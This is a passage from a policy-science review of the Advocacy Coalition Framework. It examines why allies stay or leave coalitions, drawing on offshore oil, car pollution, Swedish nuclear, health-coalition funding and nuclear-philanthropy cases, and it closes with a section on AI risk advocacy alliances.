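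Patrons that fund only groups they agree with will produce few pairs of organisations that disagree but share a funder, so researchers need patrons that deliberately fund mixed alliances. Even then, a patron that funds eight organisations in a subsystem of 60 creates only 28 pairs with a common funder, out of 1,770 possible pairs. If the eight split evenly into two camps, 16 of the 28 pairs disagree. Since all 16 depend on the same patron and the same eight organisations, one unusually good convenor could account for the whole result. Researchers would have to combine data from several subsystems and include alliances whose patrons have left as well as those whose patrons still fund them.

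## Who stays and who leaves over the long run

If shared beliefs hold coalitions together, allies who joined for a cause should stay longer than allies who joined for gain. To test this, researchers have to follow the same organisations for decades, through price shocks, elections and accidents that give some a reason to leave. They have done this in studies of offshore oil and car pollution in the United States and nuclear power in Sweden.

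### Offshore oil, 1969 to 1986

Oil companies need a federal lease to drill in American waters beyond the few miles that belong to the coastal states. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of the U.S. Outer Continental Shelf Environmental Studies Program* (1992), these leases had supplied 8 to 10% of the country's crude oil and 20 to 25% of its natural gas since the mid-1970s.

*Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems* (Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods, 1991) and a 1993 chapter by Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair used testimony at congressional hearings to study the conflict. Because Congress records testimony, a researcher can compare an organisation's position in 1970 with its position in 1985 without relying on anyone's memory. Testimony also shows what organisations said when a decision was at stake, though they were speaking to legislators they wanted to impress.

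Several events in this period could have split an alliance. A well off Santa Barbara blew out in January 1969 and covered Californian beaches in oil. The oil embargo of 1973–74 and the Iranian revolution of 1979 made domestic oil far more valuable. After 1981, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, proposed opening almost a billion acres of seabed to leasing. Yet Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair found that environmental groups stayed on one side and oil companies on the other, with federal agencies in between.

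This is good evidence that opposing sides can be stable, but it doesn't show that beliefs hold a coalition together better than interests do, because the oil companies' side was stable too. An oil company has a stake in leasing for as long as there is oil to find, so that interest can hold an alliance together for as long as a conviction can.

Sabatier and Weible note that self-interest counted for more among the oil companies. A company can lose interest in a lease sale because the price of oil has fallen, without changing its views on markets or the environment. An environmental group's reasons for opposing the sale don't depend on the price in the same way. The agencies' motives were different again, because their senior officials answer to a president who may be replaced at the next election.

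Schlager objects in *Policy making and collective action* that this research measured what organisations said, not whether they acted together. The objection matters even more over a long period, because an environmental group could have opposed leasing in every hearing for 17 years but stopped speaking to its allies early on. The transcripts could show some joint action, such as groups testifying as a panel, citing each other's studies or using the same wording, but they would miss a shared lawsuit or a private agreement about who should lobby whom.

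Testimony also leaves out organisations that stop testifying. Suppose 40 organisations testify in the early 1970s and 20 of them testify again ten years later. If 18 of those 20 are on the same side as before, the line-up looks 90% stable. But the testimony doesn't show what happened to the other 20. If half of them had dropped the issue or changed sides, only 28 of the original 40, or 70%, would still be on their original side. Groups that leave a coalition because they have run out of money are especially likely to be missing, since they can't pay someone to prepare testimony.

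### Car pollution, 1963 to 1989

Zafonte and Sabatier covered a longer period, analysing 26 years of organisations' testimony at hearings on car pollution. They looked separately at fundamental and secondary beliefs. The coalitions they studied contained interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies.

Zafonte and Sabatier found that these coalitions remained relatively stable through two events that might have broken them up. The oil embargo gave politicians a reason to relax limits on exhaust fumes, because many people blamed the early emission controls for making cars use more fuel. The 1980 elections brought in a president who had promised less regulation and gave his party control of the Senate.

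The result supports Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's prediction that line-ups last a decade or so on major controversies, and it weakens the idea that most political alliances are short-lived bargains. As with offshore oil, however, the carmakers had a lasting financial stake in the outcome. Their side may have been stable because emission limits kept costing them money, so the study can't show that shared beliefs were responsible.

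Zafonte and Sabatier also found little support for the framework's hypothesis that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow, secondary ones. If secondary beliefs are just as stable, allies will find it harder to settle disputes by compromising on details, and a coalition could break up over a deadline or a testing method even though its members agree on the main question.

The finding may have a simpler explanation. Witnesses at a hearing on a bill talk about the bill, so they may state their position on a particular deadline clearly but mention their view of government only in passing. Coders will make more mistakes scoring one vague sentence than three clear paragraphs. Those mistakes look like changes of mind when researchers compare one year with the next, and they could hide a real difference in stability. The finding should be checked against sources in which organisations explain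 their general views at length, such as annual reports or policy platforms.

Zafonte and Sabatier also found exceptions to the general stability, which are more useful than the averages for working out why allies leave. The United Auto Workers, the main union in the American car industry, is a good example of the kind of ally that might leave. The union supported strict emission limits in 1970, but in 1977, after many of its members had lost their jobs in a recession, it lobbied alongside the carmakers to delay the limits. Its leaders may have cared about clean air as much as before, but the policy now seemed likely to do more harm to the members who elected them.

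Sabatier and Weible describe something similar for whole coalitions. In a recession, a coalition that favours regulation may reconsider how its demands affect the industries it targets. But they think outside shocks mainly redistribute resources and open or close the places where groups can appeal a decision. A coalition can therefore lose influence while keeping all its members.

### Swedish parties and nuclear power

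Disputes over nuclear power had badly hurt Swedish political parties by the late 1970s. The Social Democrats lost office in 1976 after four decades in power, and the new prime minister had campaigned against reactors. The three-party government that replaced them broke up over the same issue in 1978.

On 28 March 1979, less than six months before the next Swedish election, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Social Democrats had rejected a referendum on nuclear power, but within days of the accident they supported one, so voters would decide the question after the election.

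To explain what happened, Nohrstedt (2005) tested whether politicians had learned something about the danger of reactors from the accident or had acted to protect their political interests. He found that short-term interests in votes and party unity were important and that learning was less prominent, though it helped to explain how those interests affected the parties' choices.

In March 1980, Swedes voted on three options for nuclear power, all of which involved eventually ending it. The Social Democrats backed letting twelve reactors run until the country could replace them, and this option narrowly beat a proposal to close the existing reactors within ten years. Parliament later set 2010 as the end date. Ten reactors were still running that year, and parliament voted to let companies replace them with new ones.

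*Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, Nohrstedt's dissertation on the claim that crises open the way to major policy change, found that the advocacy coalitions in Swedish nuclear policy were stable over time. It also found that strategic considerations mattered more than learning. Both findings could hold if most organisations stayed in their coalitions while a few parties moved tactically, trading core beliefs for votes. A count of members would then show a stable coalition, even though the members that moved were the ones with votes in parliament.

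It matters how a researcher weights departures. Suppose a coalition has 30 members and loses only one, a party with 40% of the seats in the legislature. By headcount it has kept 97% of its members, but it may have lost any chance of passing a law. The most useful allies may also have the most reason to leave, since they have to satisfy people who care about many other things.

Nohrstedt's case comes from one country, Sweden, during a crisis just before an election, when tactical motives should be strongest. Parties may be more loyal to their allies in quiet years, when few voters are paying attention.

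### Why leaders of cause groups have less room to move

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith hypothesize that leaders of purposive groups are more constrained in what they can say than leaders of material groups, because their members joined for a cause. This could explain differences in loyalty.

Suppose an environmental group has 10,000 members who each pay $50 a year because they want to stop offshore drilling. If its director endorses limited drilling and 3,000 members resign, the group loses $150,000 of its $500,000 income. Members of an oil trade association, by contrast, join to protect their profits, so its director can praise renewable energy, accept stricter safety rules or say that climate change is serious, as long as the member companies still expect to make good profits.

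If this is right, cause-driven allies should be steadier. An opponent can't easily buy them off, because the benefit they want is the policy itself. Suppose fishermen and environmentalists campaign together against a drilling platform that would cost the fishermen $2 million a year in lost catch. If an oil company offers the fishermen $3 million a year, they have a good reason to drop out. The environmental group could accept a donation, but the money wouldn't compensate the seabirds its members joined to protect.

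The same constraint makes such allies harder to bargain with. Sabatier and Weible expect compromise to be harder between people who think acting rightly means following rules and people who think it means bringing about the best consequences. A group that thinks drilling is wrong may refuse a deal that would reduce total drilling, and its allies then have to choose between the deal and the group.

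Cause groups sometimes accept such deals. Get Oil Out!, which Santa Barbara residents founded after the 1969 spill, agreed in 2008 to support an oil company's plan for new drilling off California in return for fixed dates for closing its existing platforms. State officials rejected the plan the next year. The group could argue that the deal served its cause, which suggests that leaders of purposive groups have some freedom to choose their methods if members trust their goals. That freedom probably depends on whether members joined to achieve an outcome or to take a stand.

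Outside money also changes whom the leader has to satisfy. If a foundation provides most of the environmental group's income, the resignation of 3,000 members is a much smaller threat. The group may be free to accept a compromise its members dislike, provided its patron approves, or to stay in an alliance they wouldn't support. Its steadiness would then depend on the patron's, and a researcher who classified the group as purposive and expected it to stay put would be wrong to treat its members' beliefs as the main constraint.

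### Measuring how constrained a group is

Two recent studies revise the hypothesis in different ways. If Pechmann and Hinkel's finding about German munitions holds more widely, the oil association and the environmental group above are both constrained, but on different issues. This seems more plausible than the original hypothesis, since a trade association probably can't give away its members' profits as easily as it can change its views on nature.

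In *Extending the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a study of disputes over offshore wind farms, Aerang Nam argues that researchers have usually treated constraint in general terms. She proposes measuring it by the breadth of the beliefs organisations express in public and the intensity with which they express them. This measure can distinguish slightly constrained groups from severely constrained ones. According to Nam, the pattern varies with the type of organisation, even among members of the same coalition.

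It helps to separate breadth from intensity. For example, suppose three allies oppose a wind farm, and there are eight arguments against it.

| Organisation | Arguments it makes, out of 8 | Average strength, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing association | 2 | 4.5 |
| Conservation charity | 6 | 3 |
| Town council | 5 | 1.5 |

The fishing association talks about little except lost fishing grounds and safety at sea, but it is emphatic about both. The charity makes most of the arguments in a moderate tone, and the council makes several without much force. If a single measure of constraint were used to rank the three, the order would depend on whether narrowness or caution counted for more. Measuring narrowness and caution separately also gives some idea of what might make each ally leave. The association might withdraw its opposition if the developer moved the turbines away from its fishing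 grounds, whereas the charity would still have several objections.

Public statements are sensible to measure because researchers can observe them and the 1993 hypothesis was about the positions leaders express. They are less useful for predicting departures, since an organisation may be emphatic in public because it is preparing to trade its support for something, and a quiet one may be loyal. The hypothesis also implies something about change over time, so testing it would require applying Nam's measures to the same organisations in several years and checking whether those that spoke most narrowly also changed least.

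### New categories for coalitions that don't last

Weible and colleagues revised the definition of a coalition in 2020, describing an ideal type with all five attributes and several subtypes that lack some of them. They also separated the concept of a coalition from the methods researchers use to identify one. A researcher who finds only matching statements, as in the offshore oil hearings, therefore has evidence of one attribute and should not assume the others.

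Removing one attribute at a time helps show how this works. The examples in the table are illustrations, not Weible and colleagues' own categories.

| What the alliance lacks | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | Hunters and animal-rights campaigners who fight the same dam together |
| Coordination | Environmental groups that all oppose drilling but work alone |
| Resources | Like-minded residents who meet every month but can't afford a lawyer |
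| Stability | Groups that agree and campaign together on one bill, then go their separate ways |

The last alliance is especially important here because its members share beliefs but separate anyway. Under the older view, a researcher might have ignored it as too brief to count, or decided that its members' beliefs must not have been very similar. If the attributes are treated separately, the researcher can ask how often alliances that begin with shared beliefs and coordination last, and whether those with more resources last more often.

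Weible and Henry argue that the archetype of a lasting, like-minded coalition now impedes progress in the field. They propose a way to classify coalitions at a given moment, a way to represent how coalitions change shape, and an account of why they change or stay stable. This is a research programme more than a set of findings. It makes the framework easier to apply to short-lived or loosely organised alliances, but harder to test. If almost any combination of attributes counts as some type of coalition, researchers who claim that beliefs hold coalitions together have to specify which types they mean, or no case will count against the claim.

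The form of government affects who belongs to the core. In countries where officials and peak associations settle policy by consensus, Sabatier and Weible describe coalitions as having "solid cores with fuzzy edges", a phrase they quote from Larsen, Vrangbaek and Traulsen (2006). Moderates at the edge mediate between coalitions. An ally in such a country that starts talking to the other side may be playing its usual role as a mediator, and counting it as a defector would exaggerate how unstable the coalition is.

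A policy can also change the coalition that fought for it. *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* (Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt, 2019) traces how the results of earlier German energy policies led organisations to join or leave the opposing sides between 1983 and 2013. For example, Germany paid producers of wind and solar power a guaranteed price, which gave solar panel makers and farmers with turbines a reason to defend the payments. The success of the early supporters of renewable energy, who had mostly been motivated by a cause, brought them allies who were motivated by income.

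Such allies may be quite dependable while the policy lasts. Their payments, unlike a foundation grant, depend on the law the coalition wants to protect, so they have their own reason to defend it. But by cutting the payments, a government can both shrink the coalition and weaken its ability to resist further cuts. Believers who stayed through the years before the law existed are the most likely to remain if it ends.

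### Counting the departures

The long-run studies show that coalition membership in major controversies can stay stable through large shocks. They don't show that shared belief is the cause, because both sides in the offshore oil and car pollution disputes had other lasting reasons to stay. A better comparison would sort members by their main reason for belonging and record how each responded to different pressures.

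| Main reason for belonging | The policy becomes costly for the member | Opponents offer the member a private deal | Outside funding for the alliance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the cause | Usually stays | Usually refuses | Keeps its position but does less joint work |
| Financial stake in the policy | May change sides | Accepts if the offer is large enough | Usually stays |
| Grant from a patron | Stays if the grant covers the cost | Accepts if the offer is worth more than the grant | Usually leaves |

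The rows are inferences from the rival accounts, and many organisations would fit more than one row. A researcher would need to assign each organisation to a row when it joined the coalition, using its budget, its earlier campaigns and the reasons its members gave for supporting it. Assigning rows later would be circular, because any organisation that left after a grant ended would look as if it had joined for the money.

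The study would also have to follow every founding member, including those that closed, and record joint action as well as stated positions. Interviews with people who had left would help establish their reasons, although someone who left after a private deal may prefer to describe a disagreement over principles.

A single coalition is probably too small to show whether the two kinds of group leave at different rates. If 2% of cause groups and 5% of groups with a financial stake left each year, about 18% of the cause groups and 40% of the others would be gone after ten years, a large difference for anyone running the alliance. But with 30 groups of each kind, that is five or six departures against twelve, and chance could fairly easily produce that gap. Researchers would need several such coalitions, preferably in subsystems that went through different shocks, so that a single recession or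 election didn't account for most of the departures.

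## What happens to funded coalitions when the grants end

Grants end often, and each ending gives some evidence of what held the grantees together, but scholars who use the Advocacy Coalition Framework have studied few of these cases. Most of the evidence comes from public health researchers, who study whether local partnerships of hospitals, schools, charities and government agencies outlast their first grant. They seldom ask about policy core beliefs. The closest thing they usually record is whether members share a "vision".

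Health partnerships also differ from the coalitions Sabatier had in mind. Most have no organised opponent, since nobody campaigns against goals such as reducing teenage drug use. Without an opponent there is no devil shift to keep members loyal, so if shared beliefs hold coalitions together, a health partnership should break up more easily than the environmental groups at Lake Tahoe. But a hospital or a school has its own budget and can send someone to a meeting without a grant, which a small campaign group often can't. These differences have opposite effects on survival, so survival rates for health coalitions are only a rough guide to those for advocacy coalitions.

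### About two-thirds survive

Communities That Care is an American programme in which a local board chooses and oversees projects to prevent drug use and other problems among teenagers. Pennsylvania gave each of its sites three years of start-up money. Feinberg, Bontempo and Greenberg (2008), in *Predictors and Level of Sustainability of Community Prevention Coalitions*, followed 110 of these sites using reports from board members, staff and advisers. Ninety percent continued after the first three years, and between 3% and 8% closed in each later year. About two-thirds were still running four years after the grant ended.

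Between 2000 and 2006, a larger US government programme gave $525 million to 260 coalitions that improved care for people with little or no health insurance. Only groups of local providers could apply, so organisations had to collaborate to get the money. Most received $750,000 to $1 million in the first year and smaller sums for two more. Bayne, Benz and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Sustainability and Impact of Community Coalitions*, surveyed all 260 in the spring of 2011 and received 165 replies. They counted a coalition as surviving if at least three organisations still worked together on at least one of its original goals.

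A third study, *Sustaining Evidence-Based Prevention Interventions and Community Coalitions* by Kenworthy, Johnson and colleagues, covers Tennessee coalitions that worked to prevent drug and alcohol misuse.

| Coalitions | Number studied | Time since the grant | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, prevention (Feinberg and colleagues) | 110 | 4 years | About two-thirds |
| United States, health care (Bayne and colleagues) | 165 of 260 | Roughly 5 years | 113 (68%) |
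| Tennessee, prevention (Kenworthy and colleagues) | 27 | 5½ years | 19 (70%) |

*Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention*, a review of American prevention policy, cites the Pennsylvania results as evidence that coalitions depend on continued outside funding, because a tenth of them closed immediately and a third within four years. A supporter of the belief account could reply that most were still open after four years.

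Both readings depend on how many coalitions would have closed over the same years if their grants had continued, which the studies don't report. The Pennsylvania data allow a rough guess. If 3% to 8% of such coalitions normally close each year, then the 10% that closed when the grant ended is only two to seven points above normal, and the immediate effect of losing the grant would be fairly small. But some closures in the later years could also be delayed effects of losing the grant, so those years may not show the normal rate.

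Many of the surviving Pennsylvania sites also raised at least as much money as the original grant had provided. These sites outlasted one funder, but that doesn't show they could have lasted without any. The two-thirds figure therefore can't refute the claim that money holds coalitions together, because if that claim were true, we would still expect a coalition to survive when it finds a new funder.

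### Who finds new money, and who survives without it

Feinberg and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of money from the effect of how well members worked together. They found that a coalition's overall functioning, as board members or advisers rated it, predicted both survival and later funding. Among coalitions with similar funding, functioning still made some difference to survival, which suggests that members had a reason to stay besides the budget.

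It is less clear what that reason was. A board may work well because its members agree, because they like each other, or because it has an excellent chair. Members who are committed to a coalition may also rate its board generously. An earlier study, *Sustainability of Community Coalitions* (Gomez, Greenberg and Feinberg, 2005), has the advantage of assessing coalitions before anyone knew which would last. Across 20 Pennsylvania sites, members' knowledge of prevention, the coalition's internal functioning and how closely it followed the programme's model all predicted whether the coalition lasted. Knowledge of prevention is partly a belief about what causes the problem and what works, so this result modestly supports the belief account.

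Bayne and colleagues compared the 113 surviving coalitions with the 52 that had ended. After adjusting for membership, funding and structure, they found that coalitions with experienced leaders were more likely to survive. So were those with a larger share of active members, though the difference in that share was small (79% against 74%). Freedom to spend money on either operations or programmes also helped. Sixty percent of survivors had a board of directors, compared with 26% of the others. Many survivors drew on several kinds of funder, and many said that member organisations contributed money themselves, as one would expect if members valued the coalition for more than its grant.

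Some things funders commonly ask for made no difference. Among coalitions with formal membership structures, about nine in ten of both kinds had written agreements with their members. Having a plan for life after the grant didn't predict survival either, and coalitions that set up a committee to work on one were less likely to survive. Feinberg and colleagues, however, found that planning did help. The findings may differ because Bayne and colleagues asked people in 2011 to recall what they had done years before, while the Pennsylvania reports were written at the time. The committee result may also arise because coalitions in trouble have the most reason to form one.

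Coalitions that ended had met more often than those that survived, and some of their former leaders thought the demands on members had been too heavy. That fits Schlager's emphasis on costs. In the six-group example, heavier demands would raise the cost of membership and drive out the least committed groups first. But a coalition that can't agree may also hold more meetings, so the frequent meetings may have been a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

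Kenworthy and colleagues found that increasing funding, greater expertise and formal rules such as written bylaws predicted how long prevention programmes lasted in Tennessee. This is compatible with Bayne and colleagues' finding about written agreements, because a programme can continue in one school or clinic after the coalition around it has disbanded.

### What disappears when the coordinator goes

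A coalition's office, joint work and agreement among members can end at different times. According to a literature review for ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, researchers disagree about whether "sustained" means that the coalition continues or that its activities do. The review treats survival as a matter of degree. Testing whether shared beliefs or money hold a coalition together requires checking the office, the joint work and the agreement separately.

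| What may survive | How to check | What the health studies found |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Does it still have staff, a budget or a legal existence? | Often yes, sometimes with a new funder |
| The activities | Does any member still run a project the coalition began? | Usually yes, even where the coalition had ended |
| Coordination | Do members still plan together, or at least adjust to each other? | Often yes, but less than before |
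| Shared beliefs | Do members still take the same position when nobody is paying them to? | Few researchers measured this |

Of the 52 coalitions that Bayne and colleagues counted as ended, 80% said that at least one activity from the grant period continued. That is encouraging for a health department that wants patients to get care, but a clinic that keeps a project going on its own isn't coordinating with anyone. Because the threshold for survival is three organisations, a coalition that has shrunk from 40 members to three counts as surviving, while two organisations that still work closely together count as ended.

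Membership turnover didn't predict whether a coalition survived, and some coalition leaders said that losing a distracting member had strengthened the commitment of the rest. But Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's first hypothesis is about whether the line-up of allies stays stable. A coalition that replaced most of its members in ten years would count as surviving under Bayne and colleagues' definition and would also be evidence against that hypothesis.

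*Evaluating Public Health Resources* (Freedman, Kuester and Jernigan, 2013) gives the best description of what happens to coordination when grants end. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had paid 28 state health departments to build partnerships against obesity. When the states reapplied in 2008, the CDC could afford only 23 grants, and 13 of the 28 lost theirs. Eighteen months after the money stopped, Freedman and colleagues interviewed a current or former programme manager in nine of those 13 states.

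Nearly all the states had lost the staff and systems that let them communicate widely with partners, and all had lost most or all of their ability to train and advise them. Health departments that had led the work could now only advise, and one manager said that "we aren't able to lead or direct any of the work". Another had to win back partners and reset priorities that had once been clear.

Yet partners kept coming to meetings in several states. When Freedman and colleagues asked what made this possible, managers most often mentioned partners with the same vision and goals, and also a history of working together successfully. This is close to the belief account's prediction that organisations that still agree will move from strong to weak coordination. It also fits the view that cooperation builds commitment, and the interviews can't show whether the partners agreed before they started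 working together.

The managers were describing their own partners, and the CDC did not interview any partners who had stopped coming. The CDC had also funded the states, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that states may have exaggerated the damage when talking to their former funder, which would make the decline in coordination look worse than it was. But managers who hoped to win the next grant might also have exaggerated how loyal their partners were.

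Many states replaced the grant money with funds from other sources, but these came with their own requirements, and some states shifted from obesity towards chronic disease in general. A partnership in that position keeps its organisation but changes its purpose, so checking only whether it still meets would miss the change.

Coalitions in Texas fared worse. In 2007 the state's asthma programme gave several counties seed money to start local coalitions or projects. According to *Regional Disparity in Asthma Prevalence and Distribution of Asthma Education Programs*, the programme closed in 2014 for lack of funds, many of the coalitions then disappeared, and about five years later three were active in the state. When federal money returned in 2019, the programme had to try to re-engage its former partners. Clinics and schools in those counties presumably still thought that children with asthma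 should get better care, but that agreement was too general, or too weak, to keep them in touch.

### Ending because the work is done

Some coalitions end because they have nothing left to do. Of the 52 coalitions that had ended in Bayne and colleagues' study, 17 said they had met all their goals or the community no longer needed them. The other 35 dissolved because of problems such as a lack of money or trouble within the organisation.

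If all 52 closures count as failures, the failure rate is 32%. Without the 17 that reported finishing their work, it is 35 out of 148, or 24%. Those 35 are 21% of all the coalitions that replied, and some of them closed because of organisational problems, so the share that closed for lack of money, the reason most relevant to whether grants hold coalitions together, must be lower. This assumes that respondents gave their reasons honestly, but a former director may prefer to remember finishing the job, so some of the 17 could belong with the 35.

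A coalition that closes because it has won can easily look like one that closes because its grants ended. From 2004, a group of foundations pooled grants to state and national campaigns for same-sex marriage in the United States through the Civil Marriage Collaborative. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry in every state. The collaborative and Freedom to Marry, a national campaign group, both closed within a year of the ruling because the campaign had won. A researcher who looked only at dates would see grants stopping and campaign groups closing at about the same time, as also happens when money is all that holds a coalition together.

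Three questions help to tell these endings apart:

- Was the dispute still going on when the money stopped?
- Did the members decide to close before or after they learned that the funding would end?
- Did they go on working together on other issues where they agreed, such as discrimination in jobs and housing?

The most demanding test of shared beliefs is whether an alliance continues after it wins. An alliance that shared only one demand has no reason to continue, but members who shared a wider set of beliefs should find something else to work on together, even without the original funder.

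### When MacArthur left nuclear policy

The nuclear policy field in the United States lost a major funder while its central disputes were unresolved, so what followed can't be explained by the field having finished its work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's spending on nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. The foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* dates the decision to leave to February 2021. The foundation had reviewed its strategy in late 2020 and chose to end the programme earlier than planned. It spent about $30 million on final grants. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* lists research and advocacy centres, university programmes and some grassroots projects among the recipients over the years.

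Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or nearly a third. Longview Philanthropy, a newer grant-maker, expected to give around $10 million a year, so Toma forecast a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, around a tenth of the total. She thought the total was misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other large funders. Those organisations still lose their funding if a new grant-maker supports different groups.

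Toma predicted, with "very high confidence", a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of expert staff. She knew the field well from years of working in peace and security philanthropy, but she was also arguing for more funding. She reported that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge, but did not attribute the merger to MacArthur's decision.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews conducted between December 2022 and July 2024, roughly half of them with grantees. Ten "anchor" organisations, on which much of the field relied, had received $12.8 million in flexible grants to help them prepare for the end of the foundation's support. All ten had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding. Most were anxious but hopeful about the future. A couple thought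 that their own organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

The evaluators rated the foundation's support for these groups as "good progress", the top of their scale. But part of the goal was to give anchor organisations flexible support, which the foundation could achieve just by paying the grants. The partial success in finding new money is better evidence of whether the groups can last.

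These results concern organisations' budgets. The most relevant finding on coordination is that the field lacked a shared identity. Most anchor organisations worked individually and focused on arms control and disarmament, while newer ones were more concerned with climate change or with diversity in the field. If that is right, decades of grants from the same foundation had not turned its grantees into one close coalition. This suggests that a common funder is not enough to produce strong coordination. It also makes the case a poor test of whether coordination survives a funder's departure, since there was less coordination to lose.

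The belief account could still apply to smaller clusters within the field. Suppose two disarmament groups shared information weekly under MacArthur's grants, and one then lost half its staff. If the remaining staff kept in touch with their old allies, shared belief would be a good explanation, especially as their cause was becoming more urgent, with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, due to expire in February 2026. The evaluators finished interviewing as the programme was ending, so they recorded what grantees expected more than what happened to them. Records of who closed, who merged and who still works with whom in 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence.

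Survival can also make a coalition look stronger than it is. Toma described funders who keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", as its only donor, without giving it enough to do its job well. Any count of survivors would include such an organisation as a success, and its closure after the funder left would be little evidence of what its staff believed.

### Coalitions that depend on foreign aid

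Foreign aid should offer useful cases too, because donor governments often cut aid for reasons unrelated to the groups they fund. But the framework has been applied too little outside the West to make much use of these cases. Omotoye and Holtzhausen (2026), in *Advocacy coalitions and the co-production of anti-corruption policy in Botswana*, write that its application there "remains scant".

*Donors and Domestic Policy Makers* (Mockshell, 2015) applies the Advocacy Coalition Framework to donors. Many developing countries have moved from taxing farmers to subsidising them, and Mockshell examined the part beliefs played in Ghana and Uganda. He interviewed people involved in farm policy, grouped them by the arguments they used, and found far-reaching differences in their beliefs about it.

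If donors and ministries disagree about the purpose of farm policy, both the belief account and the money account predict that their cooperation will end with the aid. A cut in aid would therefore give researchers little evidence about which account is right. Local organisations that agree with each other but not with the donor would be more useful to study, because the two accounts make different predictions about them.

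The findings fit less well with the idea that cooperation creates shared beliefs, because donors and officials in both countries had worked together for many years and large differences remained. But ministers also have to satisfy voters, many of them farmers, so their position may reflect elections more than a failure to learn from donors. Mockshell's interviews also come from one period, so they can't show whether the gap was once wider.

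Some cooperation does outlast an aid project. In one district of Malawi, young people were still using a project's method for holding local health services to account nearly two and a half years after the project ended. More than 100 of them took part in eight focus groups, but *Evaluating Young People's Ability to Sustain an Evidence-Based Social Accountability Approach* acknowledges that people willing to come to a discussion that long afterwards were bound to be more engaged than those who stayed away.

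### The coalitions nobody can find

The Malawian study is a small example of survivorship bias, because people who stay are easier to find than people who leave. The same is true of organisations. Bayne and colleagues posted a questionnaire to addresses that were several years old, and 95 of the original 260 coalitions didn't reply. The survival rate was 43% if all 95 had closed and 80% if all 95 were still working. Closed coalitions are less likely to reply, so the true rate is probably below the reported 68%.

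The choice of coalitions to follow can bias the results. The Tennessee figure covers only coalitions that had carried out prevention programmes with good evidence behind them. Many of the first health coalitions to receive federal money had already won grants from large foundations to build partnerships, so their survival may be a poor guide to what would happen to organisations that had never met before a funder introduced them.

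Respondents may introduce a further bias. Bayne and colleagues found that two-thirds of surviving coalitions had enough money for the following year, but only 38% had enough for the year after that. Nearly all were confident that they would exist in two years, but fewer than three-quarters of those thought they would exist in ten. A researcher who visited at the five-year mark would have recorded these coalitions as successes, though many of their members considered that success temporary.

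Coalitions also rarely lose all support when a grant ends. *Sustainability of the Pacific Diabetes Today Coalitions* concerns 11 coalitions whose funding ended in 2004. A year later the organisation that had supported them won a new federal grant, which helped it stay in touch with them, and it gave them free advice when they asked. If the coalitions lasted, it would be hard to say whether they did so without a patron.

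### A cut that reaches every county

Congress recently created better conditions for a test. SNAP-Ed was a federal programme that paid for nutrition education and related work in low-income communities. A law passed in July 2025 ended its mandatory funding after 30 September of that year, according to the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division (UC ANR, 2026). California's health department had used the programme to fund all 61 local health departments in the state, and coalitions from several sectors supported their work. Unspent money could cover one more year, to 30 September 2026.

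The end of SNAP-Ed is useful to study because Congress ended the whole programme, so strong and weak coalitions lost the same source of money at the same time. When a funder drops only some grantees, it may drop those that were already failing, a selection problem like the one that arises when foundations choose whom to fund. But no similar group kept its SNAP-Ed money, so researchers would have to compare coalitions that relied on it for nearly all their budget with those that relied on it for a small part. They would also have to account for the same law's cuts to food assistance and health insurance, which may give local charities more urgent things to do.

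To test the role of beliefs as well as money, researchers would need evidence of how far members agreed before the cut, such as policy statements and submissions to county boards from before July 2025. They could then ask every former member, including those of coalitions that have closed, whom it still works with and who pays for that work, and repeat the questions over ten years.

A study of this size could detect only a large difference. Suppose each of the 61 health departments had one coalition, and researchers split the coalitions into two groups of about 30 by how much their members agreed beforehand. If coordination lasted in 80% of the coalitions that agreed and 50% of those that didn't, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 70% and 55%, the gap could easily be due to chance, and researchers would have to add coalitions from other states.

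The federal obesity grants could allow a second kind of comparison, between states just above and just below the review panel's cut-off in 2008. Freedman and colleagues conducted interviews only in states that had lost. Asking partners in both groups whom they worked with five years later would have shown how much of the coordination came from the grant. A foundation that plans to leave a field could go further and choose at random which grantees get one final year of money and which get three, so that neither beliefs nor fundraising skill determines who loses support first.

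## AI risk alliances: who pays, and which beliefs the members share

An AI risk alliance joins organisations worried about severe harm from advanced AI with groups mainly concerned with other issues, such as child safety, labour or religion. Several formed in American AI policy in 2025 and 2026. Funders were still paying for AI advocacy in late 2026, so researchers can record who pays whom, and what the members believe, before the money stops.

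### Two camps in a young field

In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked for comments on AI regulation. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 of the replies, from companies, unions, campaign groups and research institutes. Every type of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses were less concerned and preferred laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors.

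This is roughly what one would expect if material and purposive groups want different things. But Tallberg and colleagues recorded what organisations wanted, not whom they worked with, so Schlager's objection to the offshore oil study applies here too. They also put unions, campaigners and researchers in one category, which is reasonable for a comparison with business but hides the disagreements that matter most inside a mixed alliance.

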